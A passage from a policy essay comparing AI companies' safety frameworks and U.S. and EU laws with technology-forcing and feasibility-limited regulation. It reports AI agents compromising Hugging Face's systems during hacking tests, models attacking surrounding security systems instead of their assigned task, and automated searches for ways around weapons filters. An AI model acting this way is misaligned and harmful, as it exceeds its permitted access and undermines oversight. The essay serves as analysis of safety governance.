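"Currently not possible" is also not a decisive objection to a technology-forcing rule. In 1972 the Academy said much the same about the technology needed for the 1975 car emission limits, which the industry met by 1981. But car makers and their suppliers could do that work themselves, whereas RAND expected level 5 to require the government's help. Congress could also postpone the car deadlines while engineers caught up, but an AI company that keeps to a capability threshold can gain time only by holding back its own models.

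Anthropic said it could have avoided the problem by defining levels 4 and 5 to be easy to meet. It decided against this because doing so "would undermine the intended spirit" of the policy, and chose commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment".

### Was Anthropic right to withdraw the promise?

Critics say Anthropic withdrew a binding promise just before it became hard to keep. A promise to stop is useful mainly when a company would rather continue, and Anthropic changed this one before it reached the higher levels. Americans for Responsible Innovation counts the company among the developers that have walked back their commitments. The change may also make Anthropic's future promises, including those in the new policy, less believable.

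The old rule was binding only in a qualified sense, since the policy was voluntary, the board could always amend it, and the footnote on rivals predated the rewrite. But while the rule stood, Anthropic would have had to show that a rival was behaving recklessly before citing that behavior as a reason to lower its own safeguards. When it published version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen".

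Anthropic's main defence is that pausing alone might not reduce total risk. If it stopped, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. A Ford executive used similar reasoning about exhaust controls in 1963.

The defence depends on the numbers. The effect of a pause on total risk is:

change in total risk = extra risk from rivals − risk avoided from Anthropic's own models

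Suppose that Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 6. If Anthropic pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls from 7 points to 6. But if its customers and researchers move to the rivals and this raises the risk from the rivals' models to 7.5 points, the pause increases the total. Anthropic did not estimate either effect in its announcement.

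A reader on the forum LessWrong, defending Anthropic in November 2026, argued that if AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic leads and 60 percent when someone else does, the company would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. The argument is valid if those figures are roughly right. But every developer has a reason to believe that it is the careful one, and if they all reason this way, none will stop.

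The other defence is that openly admitting a shortfall is better than diluting the definition of adequate safeguards. American regulators have often quietly diluted the definition, as the EPA did with vinyl chloride emissions in 1976. Anthropic kept its stricter recommendations in print alongside its weaker plans, so anyone can see the difference.

I find this defence persuasive as far as it goes.

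It leaves out a third option, though, which was to keep the old requirement and openly postpone it. When the EPA suspended the car limits, it set interim limits and a date for the full ones to return. Anthropic's recommendations have no date for becoming requirements.

### Later versions and the roadmap

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in situations the policy didn't cover. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), adds that the company "would strongly consider" doing so. Another April revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May the company rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

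Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research twice. Under version 3.4 of its policy, a company-wide doubling in the pace of AI progress meets the threshold if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely. If capabilities normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means they grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. The threshold is also met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

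In July Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. Whatever the merits of that change, Anthropic was redefining the threshold as its models approached it.

The roadmap has a mixed record. One goal was for Anthropic to find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had only "moderate confidence" of success when it set the goal, but met it almost three months early. Its automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days, while people had taken weeks or months. This suggests that a goal can lead to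 new technology even if it doesn't bind the company.

Anthropic also delayed or scaled back other goals. It postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research from May to September 2026 to use the resources for more immediate improvements. In October it said it had "broadly achieved" the substance of this work. It had built prototypes of highly secure working environments but had not focused on the matching physical security. It also retired a goal on checking that Claude behaves as intended, having done some of the testing less extensively than planned.

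### The threshold and the delay in November

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that quotes the filing. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision.

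Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the company's private figures, just under the required doubling. Zinner also reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by that date.

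The decision partly shows what the 2026 rewrite changed in practice. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, which a projection could also trigger, and it required at least level 4 security. Anthropic would probably have had to define and meet that level before training a model that reached the threshold, or else invoke the policy's footnote about rivals. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to pursue its projects and report on them. Two relevant goals were still unfinished: monitoring of its internal development work, due in January 2027, and a broad set of security improvements, due in July 2027.

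On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, which said the company had decided that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

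Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

The delay resembles the old policy, since the company set a standard it had not reached and held back a model until it could improve. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the delay as voluntary. He called stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for slowing down instead.

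Readers disagreed about how much the delay meant. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose that pretence. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but wanted a full pause in AI research while governments negotiated an international slowdown. Lifland argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

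### The four questions at each stage

| Question | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3.0 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does harm or capability fix the level? | Mostly harm | Capability for the company's plans, harm for its recommendations | The same in the policy, but the delay rested on a standard the company had not yet reached |
| Who must prove that the level is out of reach? | Anthropic, which needed a reason to lower its safeguards | Nobody | Nobody |
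| Who decides? | Anthropic | Anthropic, with some outside review | Anthropic, with reviewers whom the trust approves |
| What follows failure? | A stop | A missed or revised goal, which the company discloses | The same in the policy, but a delay in practice |

The most disputed question about versions 1 and 2 is whether they based safeguards on preventing harm. Anthropic aimed at an acceptable level of risk, but it believed the safeguards it defined were achievable, and it left the harder ones undefined. Nobody knows whether the company would have stopped as promised, because it met level 3 and then rewrote the policy before it had to meet level 4.

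It is doubtful that version 3.0 of the policy is feasibility-limited in the full sense. OSHA must choose the most protective limit that industry can achieve, and a union can sue if it thinks the agency has stopped short. Anthropic chooses goals that it considers achievable, and nobody checks whether it could achieve more. Anthropic's approach will also usually lead to less protection because it considers what one company can do while its competitors remain free to do less, whereas OSHA considers whether a whole industry can bear the cost of a rule that applies to every firm.

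## Which model do other developers and existing AI laws follow?

Anthropic now requires of itself mostly what it expects to achieve. Its main rivals still promise safeguards that are good enough for the danger, which sounds like a harm-based standard. But they decide for themselves what is good enough, and some of them take other companies' conduct into account. Three American states have passed laws that make developers publish these policies. European law comes closer to requiring a level of safety. Classifying any of these frameworks or laws as technology-forcing or feasibility-limited is an interpretation.

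### Sufficient or best available

A company can judge a safeguard against the risk or against other safeguards. In symbols, where R is the residual risk:

sufficient: R(this safeguard) ≤ acceptable risk

best available: R(this safeguard) ≤ R(any other existing safeguard)

Suppose a developer will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone uses its model to cause a catastrophe, and the best existing filters would leave a chance of 1 in 1,000. If its safeguards have to be sufficient, the developer must hold the model back until somebody builds filters ten times as good, much as under a technology-forcing rule. If they only have to be the best available, it can release the model today. For a weaker model, the best-available rule can be stricter. If ordinary filters already bring the chance down to 1 in 100,000, they are sufficient, but a best-available rule would still make the developer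 install better ones.

A promise of sufficient safeguards means little unless the company states how much risk is acceptable, and most companies don't. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk is ambiguous, because "minimize" means making the risk as small as possible, but "sufficiently" lets the company stop earlier.

### Five frameworks

The table applies the four classifying questions and adds a column on rivals. OpenAI's framework is version 2, from April 2025, which the company still used to classify a new model in September 2026. Google DeepMind's is version 3.1, from April 2026. The entries for Meta, xAI and Microsoft describe their frameworks as of December 2025, when METR compared them.

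| Developer | Level that safeguards must reach | Who proves it and who decides | If safeguards fall short | Can a rival's conduct lower the level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | An internal group must be confident of it, and company leaders decide | No release, and at the top threshold a halt to development | Yes, on three conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Residual risk at "an acceptable level" | The company, using its own assessments | No release; further development depends on security alone | Yes, as one factor in the ordinary judgment |
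| Meta | Risk below a critical threshold | Meta | A stop to development | Indirectly, because the threshold covers only what the model "uniquely" enables |
| xAI | Set scores on chosen tests | xAI | No release | Not through the scores themselves |
| Microsoft | Risk sufficiently mitigated | Microsoft | A pause in development and release | Indirectly, because it considers what existing tools already offer |

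OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches a "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches a "Critical" threshold if it creates a danger without precedent. OpenAI won't release a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards even during development. The burden of proof is on those who want to go ahead, since an internal Safety Advisory Group has to be confident in the safeguards before it recommends release, though the company's leadership can overrule the group. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that OpenAI generally didn't specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, "so the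 PF isn't much of a commitment".

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reads more like a balancing test. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the company considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do and how often related harm has occurred. It wants safeguards to be proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". This is closer to Britain's "reasonably practicable" test than to either American model. The company may also wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose specific safeguards, so its engineers may have no fixed target beforehand.

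Google DeepMind recommends security levels in advance. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework raised the recommendation for misuse risks to a new "Level 2+". The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as RAND's level 2, which is meant to stop professional hackers, plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. But Google DeepMind can also accept lower security as adequate, for instance if it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities, which is a current-practice standard.

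METR quotes Meta's blunter promise that if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". Work continues by default until Meta's own assessment finds that a model has reached the threshold. Meta also promised to protect such a model from theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". This wording closely resembles the two feasibility tests that OSHA has to pass, but no court or agency applies those tests to Meta.

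xAI was unusual in giving numbers. Before releasing a model, it required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. An outsider can check such numbers more easily than a phrase like "acceptable level". But xAI did not derive them from an amount of harm it was willing to accept. If each query had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would get at least one answer with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The limit on lying looks like a description of what models could manage at the time. xAI also described its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize".

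Microsoft sorts dangerous capabilities into low, medium, high and critical risk, and prefers descriptions to numbers because the science of measuring them is young. It promised that if it could not sufficiently mitigate a risk, it would pause development and release until mitigation practices caught up. This is the closest of the five to technology forcing because development and release can't resume until adequate mitigations exist, though Microsoft judges for itself when they do.

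Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine included conditions for halting release and eight included conditions for halting development. Amazon's and xAI's policies had conditions only for release.

### OpenAI reaches its top threshold

OpenAI had to apply the strictest clause in its framework in the summer of 2026. Under that clause, when a model reaches the Critical threshold, the company is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard in April 2025 and expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold.

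Two events led OpenAI to pause some of its model training. AI agents it was testing on hacking tasks compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then, on August 7, OpenAI determined that a different model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from graded attempts, for two weeks on its latest models. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while smaller experiments continued. It also isolated its research computers more strictly and extended its automated monitoring, which added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

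OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and announced on September 1 that Astra had met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence behind the company's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. When tested with requests designed to trick it into giving prohibited hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, which tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, Sol attempted an attack 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

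The Critical threshold seems to have had some of the effects of a technology-forcing rule, since OpenAI delayed a product, spent money and improved its safeguards. The Hugging Face incident was partly responsible, because embarrassment over it would have led the company to do some of this anyway. OpenAI also did not halt all development. It could argue that it had specified new safeguards for each piece of work before resuming it, but it described them in blog posts while the framework still had no Critical standard. OpenAI itself wrote the requirements, tested the model and decided that it had passed, in less than four weeks.

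"Sufficient" also means little without a stated limit. A refusal rate of 91.5 percent is far better than 59 percent, but whether the remaining 8.5 percent is low enough depends on what an attacker could do with those answers and how many of them other safeguards would catch. OpenAI's announcement gave no figure for the risk it would accept.

OpenAI has said that it will revise the framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual goal is a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. If OpenAI adopts this proposal, staff will have to justify continuing a training run, instead of continuing until somebody finds a reason to stop.

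### What a careless rival changes

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must then judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

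This is an escape clause, and its last condition is sensible. OpenAI could lower its safeguards in response to a laggard, but not all the way to the laggard's level, so the condition avoids the outcome that the D.C. Circuit feared for Ford in 1973.

OpenAI may seldom need the clause, though. In its ordinary judgment of whether safeguards are sufficient, the Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models and the safeguards on them. None of the three conditions applies to that judgment. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's own look sufficient without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

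Google DeepMind openly says that it considers the risk added by its own release to be "likely low" if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It does not require itself to disclose when it relies on this argument or to do better than the rival models. Meta's wording could have a similar effect, because once one public model enables an attack, it is hard to say that a later model uniquely enables it.

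The reasoning can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result for everyone. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models. Releasing one without good safeguards raises the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points. A second and a third add only 0.1 points each, because an attacker needs only one. Once all three are public, the total is 5.2 points. A company that improves its safeguards alone reduces that by 0.1 points, while all three acting together could remove nearly all of it.

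Google DeepMind acknowledges that some safeguards would reduce the risk to society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. A rule for the whole industry would solve this problem, which is the usual argument for having one. Under OSHA's statute, a competitor's disregard for an exposure limit doesn't entitle an employer to a weaker one.

### Acceptable risk in Europe

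The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public, and to ensure adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply, and developers that don't sign it must show that they comply by other means. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

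The code uses both ideas that company frameworks tend not to distinguish clearly. It applies "state of the art" mainly to methods. A signatory needs a state-of-the-art framework and must test its models with methods at the forefront of the field. This is much like a best-available standard, with an advantage over OSHA's exposure limits because it becomes stricter as methods improve, without a new rule.

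A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges each systemic risk acceptable. It must first define tiers for each risk. The code, as METR quotes it, requires these tiers to be "measurable" and to include at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory's judgment must also include a safety margin for uncertainty. If a risk isn't acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it before proceeding, even if its tests and filters are already the best in the world.

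This is close to technology forcing in form, because the level depends on risk, the developer has to justify its decision, and a developer that fails has to stop. The weak point is that each developer proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, although the Commission can challenge it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy both the European code and California's law, is an example of such a definition. It covers events that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, so it applies to much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless further measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework describes tiers of dangerous capability in some detail, but does not specify what probability of a disaster would be unacceptable. The Commission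 will therefore have to decide how much explanation to demand. If it accepts whatever developers propose, the code will require little more than their own policies do.

### The duty to publish and the duty to follow

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe their capability thresholds, their safeguards and how they review whether those safeguards are adequate before deploying a model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

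The legislature did not define "adequate." A developer has to explain how it judges its safeguards and then do what it said it would do. It can change its framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A law that holds developers to their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to block 99 percent of dangerous requests and blocks 97, while another promises 50 percent and blocks 60. The first company has broken its framework, even though it blocks far more dangerous requests than the second, which has complied. A lawyer would advise both to promise only what they are certain to achieve, which moves their commitments towards what is already feasible, whatever the legislature intended.

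OpenAI has separated its legal commitments from its more ambitious ones. It names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law. OpenAI (2026) calls the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The legal duty to comply therefore seems to apply to the newer document, and probably not to OpenAI's promise in the older one to halt development at the Critical threshold, though no court has ruled on this.

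New York came closer to requiring a level of safety. The RAISE Act, as the state's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could have followed its own framework and still broken the law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

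Illinois has passed the third of these laws. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, grouped it with the other two as a statute on safety frameworks.

### Does any law require adequate safeguards?

In July, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that "no law on the books" requires a developer's practices to address the risks of frontier AI adequately. Its August proposal was more careful, claiming that current state laws "do not guarantee that frameworks meet a standard of adequacy".

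California and New York can punish a developer for ignoring its own safety framework, but neither state's law specifies how much protection the framework must provide. A developer can therefore legally write and follow a weak framework, as long as the framework covers the required subjects and the developer doesn't mislead anyone.

The July version is too broad if it includes Europe, where developers have to mitigate systemic risks and the Commission can act against those that don't. It also leaves out ordinary negligence law. An American court can hold a company liable for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care, even if the company complied with every statute. But a negligence suit comes after the harm, and a company facing claims for thousands of deaths might not have the money to pay them. It would be fairer to say that no American statute sets in advance how much protection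 a frontier developer's safeguards must provide.

### Federal power without a published standard

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the government then held back models anyway. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

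By August, according to ARI, the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The government can therefore stop a release even if the developer objects, whereas the company frameworks leave that decision to the developer.

The US government hasn't published a level for developers to meet. A developer can't tell whether the government wants the risk below some limit, the best safeguards available or something unrelated to safety, and it doesn't know what it would have to prove. This makes the power a poor way to force the development of new technology. Car makers in the 1970s had a number to design for, even while its deadline kept moving, but an AI company that wants to invest in safeguards before its next release has no such number.

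The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, may eventually supply part of a standard. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes it as a set of voluntary commitments in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

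These duties are procedural. An auditor can check whether a company has the controls it claims to have, but needs an outside measure to judge whether they are strong enough. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. If they only require each company to write down its controls and follow them, the Accord will do roughly what California's law already does. A limit on residual risk would go further than any American AI statute.

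## Could a technology-forcing rule work for AI safeguards?

A technology-forcing rule could probably improve the security of AI models and might improve filters against misuse. Regulators would have little to measure for alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. The rule also couldn't simply copy the Clean Air Act, because Congress let car makers sell dirtier cars while they looked for a solution.

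The comparison is again mostly interpretation, though *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) uses the history of car safety to argue for rewards instead of mandates.

### What would a regulator measure?

A car's emissions can be measured in grams per mile, but evidence about the risk from an AI model is much less clear, and Anthropic's staff often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgment while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects that companies would continue developing AI dangerously, with official approval.

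AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that rules based on risk are more promising because they would give companies a reason to use a safer method even if it needed ten times as much computing power. But the paper warns that a subjective test is easier for a malicious or incompetent government to abuse.

Congress faced a similar difficulty in 1970. Nobody could show that public health required exactly a 90 percent cut in car emissions, so Congress regulated something it could measure that was closely connected to the harm. An AI rule needs a similar substitute, such as whether a skilled team can steal a model, but it doesn't need agreement on the probability of catastrophe.

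*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a substitute for measuring capability proposed by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Developers would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a newly trained model compresses text. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a milestone. The plan is voluntary, but it has the structure of a technology-forcing rule because more capable models would have to wait for better safeguards.

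Loss has the advantage of being a number, but it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. The milestone for monitoring would be even harder to define. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but thinks a complete scheme would have to make up for the drawbacks of loss.

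### Can anyone afford a delay?

When the car deadlines slipped, people breathed dirtier air for longer. That harm built up gradually, and cleaner cars later reduced it, but an AI catastrophe might leave no opportunity to correct the mistake. Suppose inadequate safeguards create a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. If adequate ones arrived six years late, as the carbon monoxide limit did, the chance of a catastrophe during the delay would be about 6 percent (1 − 0.99⁶).

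This is a good reason not to let the dangerous activity continue until the deadline, but a forcing rule does not have to allow that. The rule can hold back new models until the safeguard works, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept five reactors shut in 1979 until their owners had redone the earthquake calculations.

The threat to hold back a model is also more credible than the threat to car makers was. Refusing to certify the 1975 cars would have left Americans with no new cars to buy. Holding back the next AI model would cost investors money and might delay some benefits, such as new medicines, but people could keep using the models they already depend on.

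Westover objects that such a rule may stop development too late, and compares it to driving towards a cliff planning to brake near the edge. Someone might also steal a company's methods before the company has built anything dangerous. Both risks are reasons to set the capability trigger well below the dangerous level and to start security requirements earlier.

### Rivals, attackers and AI researchers

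The 1970 act bound every company that sold new cars in the United States, whereas an AI developer's policy binds only that developer. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei wrote that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. A federal statute would solve this problem only within the United States. That limit matters less for cars, since a dirty car in another country does Americans little harm, but a dangerous AI model could harm them from anywhere.

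Whether the United States can slow down without falling behind China depends on the size of its lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) argues that it can, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and computing power will increasingly substitute for researchers. Westover puts the lead at several months but thinks it is larger than it looks, because much of China's progress follows from American progress. Amodei would combine domestic rules with strict export controls and better protection of model weights. Competition with China is a particularly poor argument against a security rule, since the theft of an American model's weights would wipe out much of the lead.

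Unlike pollution, attackers adapt to the controls used against them. Congress required emission controls to last 50,000 miles, but AI developers would have to keep updating their safeguards as attackers' methods changed. A developer that passed a test in 2028 might fail against the methods of 2029. The rule would therefore have to specify the attacker that the safeguard must defeat, let developers choose the equipment, and require repeated tests with current methods.

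AI can also help defenders. Anthropic's automated search for weaknesses in its filters already works much faster than people do. A feasibility-limited rule would struggle to keep up, because by the time a regulator as slow as OSHA had proved what was achievable, its evidence would be out of date.

How much a rule could achieve depends partly on whether more money and computing power would advance safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the probability starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These results depend on assumptions about how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.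 If the assumptions are even roughly right, a rule that made developers invest in safety research early would be very valuable.

### A rule against the theft of model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards, and no one can make the thief give back every copy. Suppose Congress wanted to protect the most capable models against routine operations by a leading state's spies, roughly RAND's level 4. The table sets out two hypothetical laws.

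| Element | Technology-forcing version | Feasibility-limited version |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A capable state fails to obtain a usable copy of the weights | The strongest protection that frontier developers can install and afford |
| Test | A government team attacks each developer every year, using a state's methods, including recruited insiders | Inspectors check that the required controls work |
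| Deadline | January 2030, or earlier for any developer that wants to train a model above a set capability | As soon as developers can install the controls |
| Interim level | The best security at any frontier developer, within a year | None |
| Penalty | No training of new frontier models until the developer passes, and daily fines | Fines and an order to install the controls |
| Proof | The developer must convince an independent panel that the target is infeasible | The regulator must prove that the controls are feasible |
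| Escape clause | One year, renewable once, for one developer at a time, with no models more capable than its existing ones | A weaker requirement wherever a developer proves that a control won't work |

Even here, measurement is harder than it is for exhaust. If a team of testers tries n independent attacks and all of them fail, the highest success rate consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is:

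1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If three attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 63 percent, and even after thirty failures it could be as high as about 10 percent. Nobody can stage thirty full espionage campaigns a year against every developer. Testers could learn more from each attempt by starting with an employee's password or access to the internal network, and by attacking each barrier separately. The resulting estimate would still be less certain than a measurement of tailpipe emissions.

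The independent panel would do the job the National Academy of Sciences did for cars. It should hear from security suppliers as well as developers, and ask whether the government had done its part. An AI company can't find out what foreign spies are planning or vet its staff the way an intelligence agency can, so the law should require federal agencies to help. Otherwise, a developer that failed could fairly blame them.

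An escape clause that covers one developer at a time also avoids penalising the leader, as the D.C. Circuit feared would happen to Ford. A developer that passed the test could train its next model while a slower rival waited, so it would have a good reason to oppose any extension for the rival.

### Research or lobbying?

A developer facing this deadline can spend money on meeting it or on getting rid of it. All the figures that follow are hypothetical. Suppose that a research programme costs $2 billion and has an 80 percent chance of meeting the target in time. Missing an enforced deadline costs the developer $10 billion in delayed products. A lobbying campaign costs $0.2 billion and halves the chance of enforcement. If q is the chance that the government would enforce the deadline without any lobbying, the expected costs in billions of dollars are:

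research = 2 + 0.2 × 10 × q

lobbying = 0.2 + 10 × q/2

| Chance of enforcement without lobbying | Expected cost of research | Expected cost of lobbying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion | Lobbying |
| 60% | $3.2 billion | $3.2 billion | Neither |
| 90% | $3.8 billion | $4.7 billion | Research |

The developer does the research only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 60 percent. An automatic penalty and an independent panel would make lobbying less effective. If lobbying reduced the chance of enforcement by only a tenth, the developer would prefer research whenever that chance was above about 26 percent.

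A bigger penalty doesn't necessarily help. Suppose Congress raised the cost of failure to $40 billion, and the developer concluded that the government probably wouldn't dare impose it, so that q fell to 10 percent. If lobbying again halved that chance, the expected cost would be $2.8 billion for research and $2.2 billion for lobbying. Car makers in the early 1970s could reason in much the same way about the threat of closure.

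Real companies can do both. In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". The following month, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already in Congress, and thought it arguably made a dangerous release harder to stop legally than under existing law.

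### How much risk would each version leave?

Suppose, again with hypothetical figures, that a capable state has a 30 percent chance each year of stealing a typical developer's weights. The best existing security reduces that to 20 percent, and security that met the technology-forcing target would reduce it to 2 percent. The next table gives the chance of at least one theft from a developer over six years, with the technology-forcing deadline falling after three years.

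| Rule | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| Feasibility-limited, at 20% a year throughout | 74% |
| Feasibility-limited, tightened to 10% after three years | 63% |
| Technology-forcing, with an interim level of 20%, met on time | 52% |
| Technology-forcing, with an interim level of 20%, met two years late | 68% |
| Technology-forcing, with no interim level, met on time | 68% |
| Technology-forcing, with no interim level, met two years late | 84% |

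A forcing rule with an interim level does better than a feasibility limit that never changes, even if developers meet the target two years late. Without the interim level, a two-year delay makes the forcing rule the worst in the table. A feasibility limit that the regulator tightens does better than a forcing rule whose target developers meet late.

None of these numbers is reassuring, because most of the risk comes in the years before the deadline. The capability trigger lowers the risk much more. If a developer can't train a highly dangerous model until the developer passes the test, a thief in the first three years can steal only a less dangerous one. The chance that a highly dangerous model is stolen over the six years is then 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 percent, assuming no developer outside the rule builds one.

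The feasibility-limited version could still help. Westover thinks AI companies' present security is poor enough for states to steal their methods. If so, making the laggards copy the best existing controls would improve security immediately, much as American rivers benefited when polluters had to match better equipment. The interim level in the forcing version is meant to do this.

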